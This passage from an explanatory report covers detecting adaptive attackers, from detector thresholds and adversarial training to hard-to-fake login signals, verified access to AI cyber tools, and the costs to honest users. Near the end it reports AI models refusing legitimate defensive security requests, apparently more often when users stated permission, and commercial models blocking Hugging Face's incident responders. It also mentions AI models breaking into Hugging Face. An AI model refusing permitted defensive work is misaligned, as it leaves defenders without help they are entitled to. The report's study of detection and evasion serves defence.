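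The researchers then used recorded data from a large American water utility with more than 100 controllers. The cumulative sum again left the attacker less room to act undetected. Adding a closely related signal to the model reduced that room further, if the attacker could falsify only one of the two signals. In a simulated power grid, the cumulative sum did worse only at thresholds so strict that false alarms came every few seconds. The design of the grid's control system also mattered, because a controller that corrected accumulated errors eventually cancelled the effect of a manipulated device.

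The evidence for the cumulative sum is fairly strong, because results from a test plant, real data and a simulation agree. It still fails against an attacker who controls every sensor and device, because that attacker can report exactly what the model predicts while doing something else.

### Choosing thresholds at random

An operator can switch at random between a strict threshold and a lenient one. In *Feasibility of Randomized Detector Tuning for Attack Impact Mitigation*, Anand, Hassan and Sandberg (2025) asked whether this gives a better compromise between damage and false alarms than a single threshold. They assume that the attacker knows the thresholds, so any benefit must come from how damage grows with the time between false alarms.

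Suppose that an undetected attacker can do damage of 10 × √t, where t is the average number of hours between false alarms.

| Threshold | Hours between false alarms | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1 | 10 |
| Lenient | 9 | 30 |
| Strict or lenient with equal probability | 5 (average of 1 and 9) | 20 (average of 10 and 30) |
| Fixed, in between | 5 | 22.4 |

By these averages, random switching does better than a fixed threshold because the damage curve is concave, meaning that damage rises more and more slowly as t grows. If damage rose faster and faster, the fixed threshold would do better. Anand and colleagues derive conditions under which the curve is concave, both for detectors that check each step alone and for cumulative sums. They also give a single-sensor example in which the curve isn't concave and a fixed threshold does better. Their evidence is proofs and numerical examples,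 and the results for cumulative sums rely on an approximate formula for the time between false alarms.

An operator should also check which average matters. If the operator in the example switches thresholds every minute, the strict threshold causes most of the false alarms, and one occurs about every 1.8 hours rather than every five. A fixed threshold with that same false alarm rate would allow damage of only about 13. An alert budget limits the number of alarms a day, and by that measure random switching is worse in this example, even though the curve is concave.

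Randomness can also help by hiding which connections the defender is watching. In *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026), a defender who can't watch every connection in a network picks at random which ones to watch. The attacker knows the probabilities but must choose a route without knowing the current selection. If the attacker learned the selection first, the defender could do no better on average than with the best fixed arrangement. Randomizing therefore helps only if the attacker can't discover the selection in time, for example by probing the network.

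### Training against a modelled attacker

Ordinary anomaly detectors look for what is unusual, whether or not an attacker would gain from it. Petrova, Horak and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Imperfectly Observable Adversarial Actions using Anomaly Detection*, designed a detector around the attacker's gain. They treat detection as a game in which the defender chooses a detector, and the attacker studies it and picks the best response. The attacker's expected gain from an action is

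(1 − chance of detection) × reward if undetected

In the simplest version, the defender can see exactly what the attacker did. The best detector then gives the attacker the same expected gain from every worthwhile attack. To hold that gain to V, the detector must have at least a 1 − V ÷ R chance of flagging any action whose reward R is greater than V. With V = 20, it flags 80% of actions worth 100 and 50% of actions worth 40, so the attacker can expect to gain 20 from either. It ignores actions worth 20 or less. The defender then lowers V until the detector reaches the highest acceptable false-alarm rate.

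In practice an attacker's activity often mixes with a user's, so the defender sees only the total. Petrova and colleagues trained a neural network as a detector for this case. At each step they searched for the attacker's best response to the current detector, then adjusted the detector against it. They tested the result on 20,000 real DNS queries, which computers use to look up internet addresses and intruders can use to hide stolen data.

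With false alarms limited to 5%, the attacker's best expected gain was 58.75 against the trained detector and 85.83, almost 50% more, against the best of four standard detectors. Against the trained detector, the attacker chose an action that was worth less (about 147 instead of 167) and was flagged more often (about 60% of the time instead of 49%).

This advantage depends on knowing what the attacker wants. The researchers assumed that the attacker's reward was the product of two measured features of the queries, and an attacker with a different aim might find a weakness that the training did not cover. They also needed a good sample of normal behaviour. A false-alarm rate of 5% would be far too high for many organisations.

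*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing* (2026) applies a similar idea to attackers who feed false travel times to a navigation app. It aims for a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy. An attacker who wants to lengthen journeys then can't do better by switching tactics. The guarantee doesn't cover an attacker with a different goal, such as sending a particular vehicle down a certain road.

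Jia, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems*, showed that a detector can do no better than guessing when an attack differs from its training examples. They trained classifiers to recognise manipulated data from two water testbeds, using several types and sizes of manipulation. Half of the test data were manipulated, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. At one testbed, a neural network trained on large changes to sensor readings was right 99% of the time on similar changes but 50% of the time on smaller ones. A network trained on the smaller changes did well on both. Results at the other testbed were better, and one type of classifier recognised nearly every manipulation there, whichever kind it was trained on. Training on subtle attacks therefore seems wiser than training on obvious ones, but it may not cover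 every other kind of attack.

### What a sound test states

If a company says its detector catches 95% of attacks, a buyer can't judge that figure without knowing what the attackers in the test could do. *Agentic AI Security* (2025), a survey of threats to AI agents and defences against them, found that most studies test only fixed attacks. It adds that other researchers have commonly broken machine-learning defences soon after their release. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) concludes that testing one fixed attack against one fixed defence can't show that the defence is robust against an attacker who knows how it works or can keep trying.

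A test should state what the attacker knows about the detector's method, threshold and baseline. Wagner and Soto assume an informed attacker, which is a sensible default. A second test with a less informed attacker would show how much of the protection depends on secrecy. NIST, the US standards agency, organises the subject around the attacker's goals, capabilities, knowledge and adaptation, according to *WAPP* (2026), a paper on web-security rules learned from live traffic.

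The parts of the record that the attacker can write matter just as much. *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors* (2026) tested a detector that combines many sensors on a hydraulic system. The detector caught 82.8% of random corruptions of a single sensor, with a false-alarm rate of 3.18%. The paper then considered attackers who had a specific goal and could alter one to four chosen sensors. In 64.7% of the combinations of goal and sensors, the detector had a blind spot, meaning that the attacker could move towards the goal through small changes that left the detector's measurements essentially unaffected.

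The blind spots came mainly from how much data the detector discarded. It reduced the data to eight numbers, while an attacker with four sensors could adjust eight settings. When it kept four numbers or fewer, at least 98.9% of the combinations had a blind spot, and when it kept all 85, none did. A test with random corruption would have missed this problem. A test of only the most damaging attacks would have missed it too, because the type that most often caused harm also raised an alarm in at least 94.8% of cases.

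An attacker's chance of success grows with repeated attempts unless the defender reacts to the failures. Against a detector that catches 90% of independent attempts, an attacker who needs only one success gets through about 65% of the time in ten tries, but only 10% of the time if the defender locks the attacker out after the first alarm. Evaluators should therefore state how many attempts a test allows, what the attacker learns from each one, and what happens after an alarm. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that defences typically perform worse when the attacker can query the system and refine the attack.

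The developers should also set aside whole types of attack until the design is final. If they hold back only some examples of each type, they learn how well the detector recognises types they already know, and Canale's system did far worse on new ones. Arp and colleagues include data snooping, in which information from the test data influences the design, in their list of ten common pitfalls in machine learning for security. The list also includes unsuitable assumptions about the attacker, testing only in a laboratory, and ignoring how rare attacks are. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) advises researchers to read the list before they design an experiment.

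Recall should also be reported with an alert budget, the number of alarms a team can read. The survey of AI-agent defences found that most published evaluations omit the false-alarm rate, and notes that a defence that stops 95% of attacks is impractical if it also flags 40% of legitimate behaviour. In an organisation with a million events a day, ten of them attacks, such a detector would produce about 400,000 false alarms a day. A team that could read 100 alarms a day, picked at random, would find a real attack about once every 14 months. A fairer test is to rank events by the detector's suspicion score and count the attacks among the highest-ranked events, up to the number the team can read.

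That count also leaves out how long an attack lasted before somebody noticed it. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) recommends testing detectors on a continuous stream of events against attackers who adapt, and measuring the total harm as well as the share of attacks detected. A detector that catches every thief within a month has perfect recall over that month, but a bank would also want to know how much the thieves took before they were caught.

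## Which signals are hard for an attacker to supply, and what does requiring them cost honest people?

A defender can raise the limit on recall by adding a new signal, but only until attackers can supply that signal too. The signal's performance on past attacks is a poor guide to how hard it is to supply, because those attackers may have had no reason to imitate it.

Suppose a bank compares two login signals, using invented figures. A browser the bank has seen before appears in 95% of customers' logins and 5% of thieves', so it multiplies the odds that a login is honest by 95 ÷ 5 = 19. A confirmation signed by a chip in the customer's phone appears in 90% of customers' logins and 30% of thieves', because some thieves have also stolen the phone, so it multiplies the odds by only 3. The browser is far more useful on past data, but if copying one costs €20 and an account holds €500, thieves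 will start copying browsers. Once a familiar browser appears in 95% of thieves' logins too, its multiplier falls to 1. The phone's multiplier stays at 3 if getting past the chip would cost thieves who haven't stolen the phone €2,000, which is more than the account holds.

The weight a signal gets should depend on how hard it is to fake compared with what the attacker could gain, as well as on how well it separated past attacks from normal use. A signal that is easy to fake is still useful when it's missing. Some thieves won't bother to copy a customer's browser, so a bank can count an unfamiliar browser against a login, but a familiar one shouldn't clear a login that looks suspicious for other reasons.

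### Ranking signals by the cost of faking them

| Signal, from cheapest to fake to most expensive | What an attacker needs |
|---|---|
| Text that the user writes | One sentence |
| Data copied from a device | Malware or a fake website, or the price of a stolen profile |
| Records that an independent party keeps | A false entry, a stolen identity, or the time to earn a genuine entry |
| A message signed by hardware | The device, control over it, or its owner's cooperation |

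Device data is easy for an attacker to copy because any website can read a browser fingerprint. In *Phish in Sheep's Clothing*, Lin, Ilia and colleagues tested whether copied fingerprints would let them log in to 16 popular services without the usual second proof of identity. They succeeded at ten, including a bank, a credit card company and a cryptocurrency exchange. Some of the others blocked them because they also required an IP address that the victim had used before. The researchers advise services to use fingerprints only together with other signals.

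The order is a rule of thumb. An independent record is only as reliable as the checks made by whoever keeps it, and a patient attacker can build a genuine one, as Jia Tan did at XZ Utils. A hardware signature proves that somebody used a particular key, but not who used it or what they intended.

### Binding a session to one device

After a user logs in, the website gives the browser a session cookie, which the browser sends with every later request. Anyone who copies the cookie is logged in too, without the password or the second proof of identity. Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger (2026), in *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials*, write that no software on any operating system can reliably stop malware from copying cookies. Websites used to look for signs of stolen cookies being used, but persistent attackers often avoided detection.

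Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC), a standard that Google is developing with Microsoft and others, makes the copied cookie useless instead:

1. When the user logs in, the website asks the browser to register the session.
2. A security chip in the computer creates two linked keys. The private key never leaves the chip, and the browser sends the public key to the website.
3. The website issues a cookie that expires soon.
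4. When the cookie expires, the browser has to answer a challenge from the website, which the chip signs with the private key.
5. The website checks the signature against the public key and issues another short-lived cookie.

To take illustrative lifetimes, a thief who copies an ordinary 30-day cookie may have 30 days to use it. If the cookie lasts ten minutes and each new one requires a signature from a chip in the victim's computer, the thief has at most ten minutes. Perfectly imitating the victim's browser and location doesn't help, because the website no longer relies on them to recognize the visitor.

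W3C's draft standard, *Device Bound Session Credentials* (2025), lists what the method does not prevent. Malware still on the victim's computer can use the session there, and can probably get the chip to sign. The method at least forces the attacker to work from the victim's machine, which should make the malware easier to detect, according to the draft. But malware already present when the user logged in may have registered a key that the attacker controls. The website also gets no guarantee of the device's identity or state. A thief who logs in with a stolen password gets a valid new session bound to the thief's own computer.

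Device signals can't catch a transfer that a customer has been tricked into making, for example by a fraudster posing as the bank, because the device, location and signature are all genuine. British customers lost about £450 million to this general kind of fraud in 2024, according to UK Finance, the banks' trade association. To catch these payments, a bank has to check something else, such as the account receiving the money.

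W3C, which sets web standards, published the first working draft of Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) in August 2025. After two public trials, Google released the feature in Chrome for Windows in April 2026, with macOS to follow. By 28 May it was on by default for Google's business customers and personal Google accounts in that browser, according to Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026). Other websites have to add support themselves.

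Ackerman and colleagues report a "significant reduction in session theft" for protected sessions but give no figure. Thieves may have moved to unprotected accounts, so total theft could have fallen by less. People whose computers have no security chip don't get the protection. For these users, Google is exploring keys stored in software, but malware could probably copy those more easily.

### What login challenges stopped at Google

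Google's study *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019) examined the extra checks that Google required when a login seemed suspicious. It covered 350,000 attempts to hijack users' accounts and is the largest published comparison of evidence that is easy to fake with evidence that is hard to fake. Bots made 300,000 of the attempts, phishers (who trick people into typing their passwords into fake websites) made about 51,000, and attackers targeting a particular victim made 453. The attacks date from early 2018, so the exact rates describe that period.

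The researchers also measured how often honest users passed the same checks. The table compares phishers with users who logged in from an unfamiliar device and network.

| Check | Phishers who passed | Users who passed |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the login on a registered phone | 1% | 38% |
| Type a code sent by text message | 4% | 62% |
| Type a code sent to a backup email address | 8% | 5% |
| State the phone number on file | 74% | 65% |
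| State the usual login location | 90% | 77% |

Phishers passed the last two checks more often than honest users did. Fake websites had probably collected the phone number and location along with the password, while honest users forgot them, gave up or chose another check. A correct answer therefore made it slightly more likely that the person was a thief. The backup email figures are harder to interpret, because 92% of honest users abandoned that check. The group counted as honest may also include a few hijackers whom Google hadn't recognised.

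Checks that required the victim's phone worked much better, but less well against attackers with a particular target. Of these attackers, 24% got past the text-message code and 10% got past the approval prompt. Doerfler and colleagues suspect that attackers tricked victims into passing on the code or approving the login. The prompt shows the login's location and type of device, which gives the victim a chance to notice that something is wrong. No attacker got past a physical security key, but the sample was so small that the margin of error for phishers was 28 percentage points.

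In the study, phishers faced checks only after logging in from a country new to the account. The success rates therefore don't cover thieves who appeared to be in the victim's country. Those thieves might not have faced a check, and residential proxies have since made it easy to rent a connection there.

### Signed positions and decoy accounts

Location would be a stronger signal if someone other than the user confirmed it. Civilian satellite navigation signals traditionally carried no signature, so anyone with a suitable transmitter could imitate them. In July 2025 the EU declared a free authentication service operational on its Galileo satellites. Each satellite sends a short code with its navigation data. About half a minute later, it sends the key used to generate the code, which lets a receiver check that the code matches the data. To forge a matching code in time, an attacker would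 need the key before its release.

The service doesn't stop an attacker who records genuine signals and rebroadcasts them with a delay, because it authenticates the data but not the time of arrival, which the receiver uses to calculate distance. Authentication also protects only the receiver from false signals. A bank sees just the position that the phone reports, and a thief who controls the phone's software can report any position, so the receiver itself has to be hard to tamper with. The service suits newer European tachographs, the sealed devices that record lorry drivers' hours and journeys, because the driver has a motive to falsify the record but does not control the device's software.

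A decoy account exists only as a trap, so legitimate users have no reason to touch it. It normally has no activity, so an intruder can match normal behaviour only by leaving it alone. Decoys also ease the base-rate problem. If staff and intruders each stumble on a decoy once a month (invented figures), half of the alarms are real, compared with about 1% for the monitor that reviewed a million events a day.

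Decoy passwords make it hard for an attacker to tell which stolen password is real. In *Honeywords* (2013), Juels and Rivest proposed storing several false passwords beside each real one, with a separate, well-protected server recording which is real. If a service stores 19 false passwords per user, a thief who steals and decodes the password file and then picks at random has a 95% chance of choosing a false password and raising an alarm. A thief has better odds if they can guess which password a person would have chosen, for example from an older leak.

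Decoys barely inconvenience customers, but they detect only intruders who explore. They won't detect a thief who buys one customer's password and uses only that account.

### Scores that innocent details can't lower

Many monitors add points for suspicious features and subtract points for harmless ones, which gives attackers a reason to add harmless features. Suppose a malware detector flags any program that scores at least 4. A malicious program with two suspicious features, worth 3 and 2 points, scores 5. If its author adds two features that legitimate programs often have, each worth −1, the score falls to 3 and the program passes.

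In a monotonic classifier, adding a feature can never lower the score. The simplest version is a weighted sum

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, with every weight w ≥ 0

where x is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it isn't. The malicious program now scores 5 however many innocent features its author adds. But innocent features also carry real information. An honest backup program might have the same two suspicious features and three innocent ones, so the ordinary detector would give it 2 points and the monotonic one 5. To avoid flagging it, the operator has to raise the threshold and miss some attacks.

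*Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (Incer, Theodorides, Afroz and Wagner, 2018) tests a classifier designed so that adding features to a program can't make it look less malicious. In experiments using more than a million programs, this monotonic classifier caught 62% of malware newer than its training data at a 1% false-alarm rate, a drop of about 13% from an unrestricted classifier. The comparison excludes attackers who pad their programs, against whom the unrestricted classifier could do far worse. An attacker who can remove the suspicious features can still evade the monotonic classifier.

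A bank could apply the same principle to logins by letting only hard-to-fake signals lower the risk score. FRAUDAR's group score and the risk limit in Canale's triage policy already work in a similar way. The drawback, as with the malware detector, is that the bank would give up evidence that usually identifies honest customers correctly.

### Verified access to AI models

AI companies have begun to ask for evidence that a user is a security researcher, which is harder to fake than an unsupported claim. Anthropic's generally available models have safeguards that "block most cyber work", according to *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), but verified professionals can apply to have them reduced. OpenAI follows the premise that "access should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards" (*Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all*, 2026).

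Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three levels. Individuals and organisations can apply for Defense Access, which covers work such as analysing malware and responding to break-ins. Red Team Access, for authorised test attacks on systems, is open only to organisations, with up to 75 users each. Specialized Access covers tests of critical systems such as power grids. It allows at most 25 users, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government.

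Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations supply their registration details. A testing firm that wants Red Team Access can offer a recognised accreditation or public credit for finding a security flaw. A smaller firm without these needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with recognised certificates, and a recent report, contract or client reference. Anthropic prefers links to registers it can check independently, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

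These requirements follow the ranking of signals by how hard they are to supply. An attacker could found a company and wait a year, and a government could easily afford to. But the attacker would also have to find two certified testers and leave names and documents that investigators could trace. The extortionist who claimed genuine bug bounties might meet the requirements more easily. Verification establishes who someone is and what work they have done, but it doesn't rule out misuse.

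It also doesn't settle whether a particular test is lawful. In-house testing teams have to confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. That confirmation is a promise about future work, so the model may still depend on the user's word about an individual target.

Anthropic therefore continues to monitor members after approval. Members must normally let it retain their data to look for misuse, although some organisations are exempt. According to Anthropic, the programme also requires human review of automated safety flags by default. Some uses, such as extortion and the mass destruction of data, remain forbidden at every level, and the company can narrow or withdraw access.

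Another risk is that a thief who takes over a verified account inherits its permissions. Even at the lowest level, organisations must replace their API keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026 they may not use long-lived keys and must adopt login methods that resist phishing.

OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two levels. Individuals can apply for Daybreak Blue, which covers defensive work, but OpenAI normally reserves Daybreak Red for organisations. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that checks on individuals include a government ID. Individuals also need a physical security key that supports attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about itself. OpenAI checks this statement at registration to confirm the key's model. A login key stored on a phone or in a password manager doesn't qualify, because OpenAI wants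 one that nobody can copy. Some safeguards still apply after approval, even at the higher level.

Google selects its partners more directly, using Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* to give early access to defenders it considers a priority, such as governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications companies. According to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026), Google had not published its selection criteria when it announced a restricted security model in July 2026, so researchers outside those groups had no published standard to meet.

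### Who gets stopped by mistake

Travellers and people who use privacy tools often look like account thieves. When Makowski and Pöhn logged in through VPN servers abroad or through Tor, a network that hides a user's location, Google often demanded extra proof. Facebook blocked two of the six test accounts without giving a reason. Uploading a photo lifted a suspension, but further logins led to another block. The test accounts were for invented people, so Facebook may have had good reason to distrust them, but an honest traveller could have produced the same pattern of logins.

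Shops and banks also turn away honest customers. *Solving the "False Positives" Problem in Fraud Prediction* (Wedge, Kanter and colleagues, 2017) cites estimates that about one customer in six had a valid payment declined in the previous year, and that only one in five payments flagged as fraud was fraudulent. Those estimates are old and come from the industry, but they are consistent with attacks being rare, since even a low error rate on honest payments then produces many false alarms.

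Requiring these signals can mean that security researchers are refused help when they need it. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests to AI models from an American competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them. They refused 34.3% of requests for help analysing malware and 43.8% of requests for help making a system harder to attack.

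Stating a legitimate purpose seemed to make refusal more likely. Models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned permission or the competition, compared with 11.6% of the others. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have learned to associate such statements with attempts to trick them. If so, the models had sensibly stopped treating a claim anyone can make as evidence of innocence, but had begun to treat it as evidence of guilt, even though honest people make it too.

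The evidence for this effect is limited. The published rates imply that only about 6% of the requests contained such a statement. When the researchers removed it from the refused requests, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%, but resending the requests unchanged might also have lowered the rate, because models don't always give the same answer twice. The three models date from 2024. In the Talos logs, which come from more recent attackers, models accepted similar claims without checking them, so the problem seems to be inconsistency as much as excessive suspicion.

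In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. To analyse the intrusion, its staff had to submit large numbers of the attacker's commands to an AI model. They first tried commercial models, which blocked the requests because their safeguards could not tell "an incident responder from an attacker", according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Fortune (2026) identifies those models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The staff switched to a Chinese model with downloadable weights and still finished in hours, but a victim without the skill to run its own model might have had no alternative.

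Some honest people can't complete verification. The World Bank estimates, based on 2021 data, that about 850 million people have no official proof of identity. Probably few of them apply for access to security tools, but banks and public services increasingly ask for the same documents. Some people who apply to OpenAI live in regions where Daybreak is unavailable, and some own an unsupported model of security key. A user who loses every key and recovery code may lose the account permanently.

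The verifier can also make mistakes. OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the people affected and apologised. They had to apply again, with no guarantee of approval. OpenAI's support staff can't override a verification decision or explain the checks behind it.

Anthropic's criteria include an organisation's legal environment and the risk that somebody could compel it to share access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These are reasonable concerns about misuse, but researchers can't change the laws of the country where they work. Red Team Access is open only to organisations, so a skilled independent tester can't get it, whatever evidence they offer.

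### How stricter rules burden honest people

Two studies from 2019 explain why such burdens are hard to avoid. Both concern strategic classification, in which people know how a decision-maker scores them and can spend money, time or effort to raise their score, for example by collecting documents.

*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, by Milli, Miller, Dragan and Hardt, defines the social burden of a rule as the average cost a qualified person must incur for the rule to accept them. Suppose three honest applicants naturally score 60, 70 and 80, and no dishonest applicant naturally scores above 55. If nobody could change their score, a threshold of 60 would separate the two groups perfectly and impose no burden on the honest applicants.

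If anyone can buy points at €5 each, nobody will buy more than 15, because acceptance is worth €75. A dishonest applicant can then reach 70, so the decision-maker has to raise the threshold to 71. The honest applicants now need 11, 1 and 0 extra points, which cost €55, €5 and nothing. The rule still makes no mistakes, but the social burden has risen from zero to an average of €20 per honest applicant.

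Milli and colleagues prove that, in their model, raising the threshold to stay accurate against people who manipulate their scores always either increases the burden on qualified people or leaves it unchanged. They also show conditions under which a higher threshold widens the gap in burden between an advantaged and a disadvantaged group. In American credit-score data, a stricter threshold put a larger additional burden on creditworthy Black borrowers than on creditworthy white ones.

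In *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan study what happens when one group pays more than another for the same improvement. Suppose points cost disadvantaged applicants €15 each, so they can afford at most five. An honest disadvantaged applicant who starts at 60 can reach only 65, while a dishonest advantaged applicant who starts at 55 can reach 70. No single threshold gets both right, because a threshold of 65 accepts both, a threshold of 71 rejects both, and anything from 66 to 70 accepts the dishonest applicant and rejects the honest one. Hu and colleagues prove that whenever the two groups' costs differ in this way, the decision-maker's best rule wrongly accepts some advantaged people and wrongly rejects some disadvantaged ones.

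The obvious remedy, subsidising the disadvantaged group (for example by paying part of its costs), can leave both groups worse off. Hu and colleagues found cases where the decision-maker responds to the subsidy by changing the rule, and only the decision-maker benefits.

These results come from simplified models and one set of credit data, and neither study measured a fraud or intrusion detector. Both also assume that honest and dishonest people in the same group find it equally hard to gain a point. Device-bound credentials are valuable because that assumption doesn't hold for them. A customer with a suitable computer can sign a challenge at no cost, while a thief elsewhere has to get hold of that particular computer. A subsidy is also safer here, because a free security key lets its owner prove who they are but doesn't let a thief sign with a customer's registered key. But for a customer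 who can't afford or use the device, the requirement has the same effect as the higher threshold.

### Extra checks and appeals

Defenders reply that a suspicious score need not lead to a refusal. Doerfler and colleagues note that blocking every suspicious login would lock out many honest users, so Google asks for more proof instead. In their study, more than 97% of users who faced a check got into their accounts within a short time, about the same as with passwords alone. If a million people faced a check, that rate could still leave almost 30,000 without access for longer.

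An alternative check has to be nearly as hard to fake as the first, or attackers will use it. Google picked the strongest check the account holder should have been able to pass, and didn't let people switch to a weaker type just because they failed it. This stopped thieves from choosing a question they could answer, but it could also lock out an honest user until they were back on a familiar device or network.

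Appeals raise the same difficulty, because an explanation to a support agent is another field the attacker controls. The better procedures ask for different evidence rather than a more convincing explanation. Anthropic lets rejected applicants apply again after seven days and recommends this mainly for those who have stronger evidence. In the meantime, it grants a lower level of access to applicants who qualify for it. OpenAI makes users who recover an account with a saved code wait 48 hours. The delay inconveniences honest users, but it may give the real owner time to notice that someone else is trying to take over the account.

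A service can also limit what each account can take, as in the marketplace example, instead of excluding people who lack the right device. A bank could let a customer without a security key make small payments but ask for stronger proof, perhaps at a branch, before large ones.
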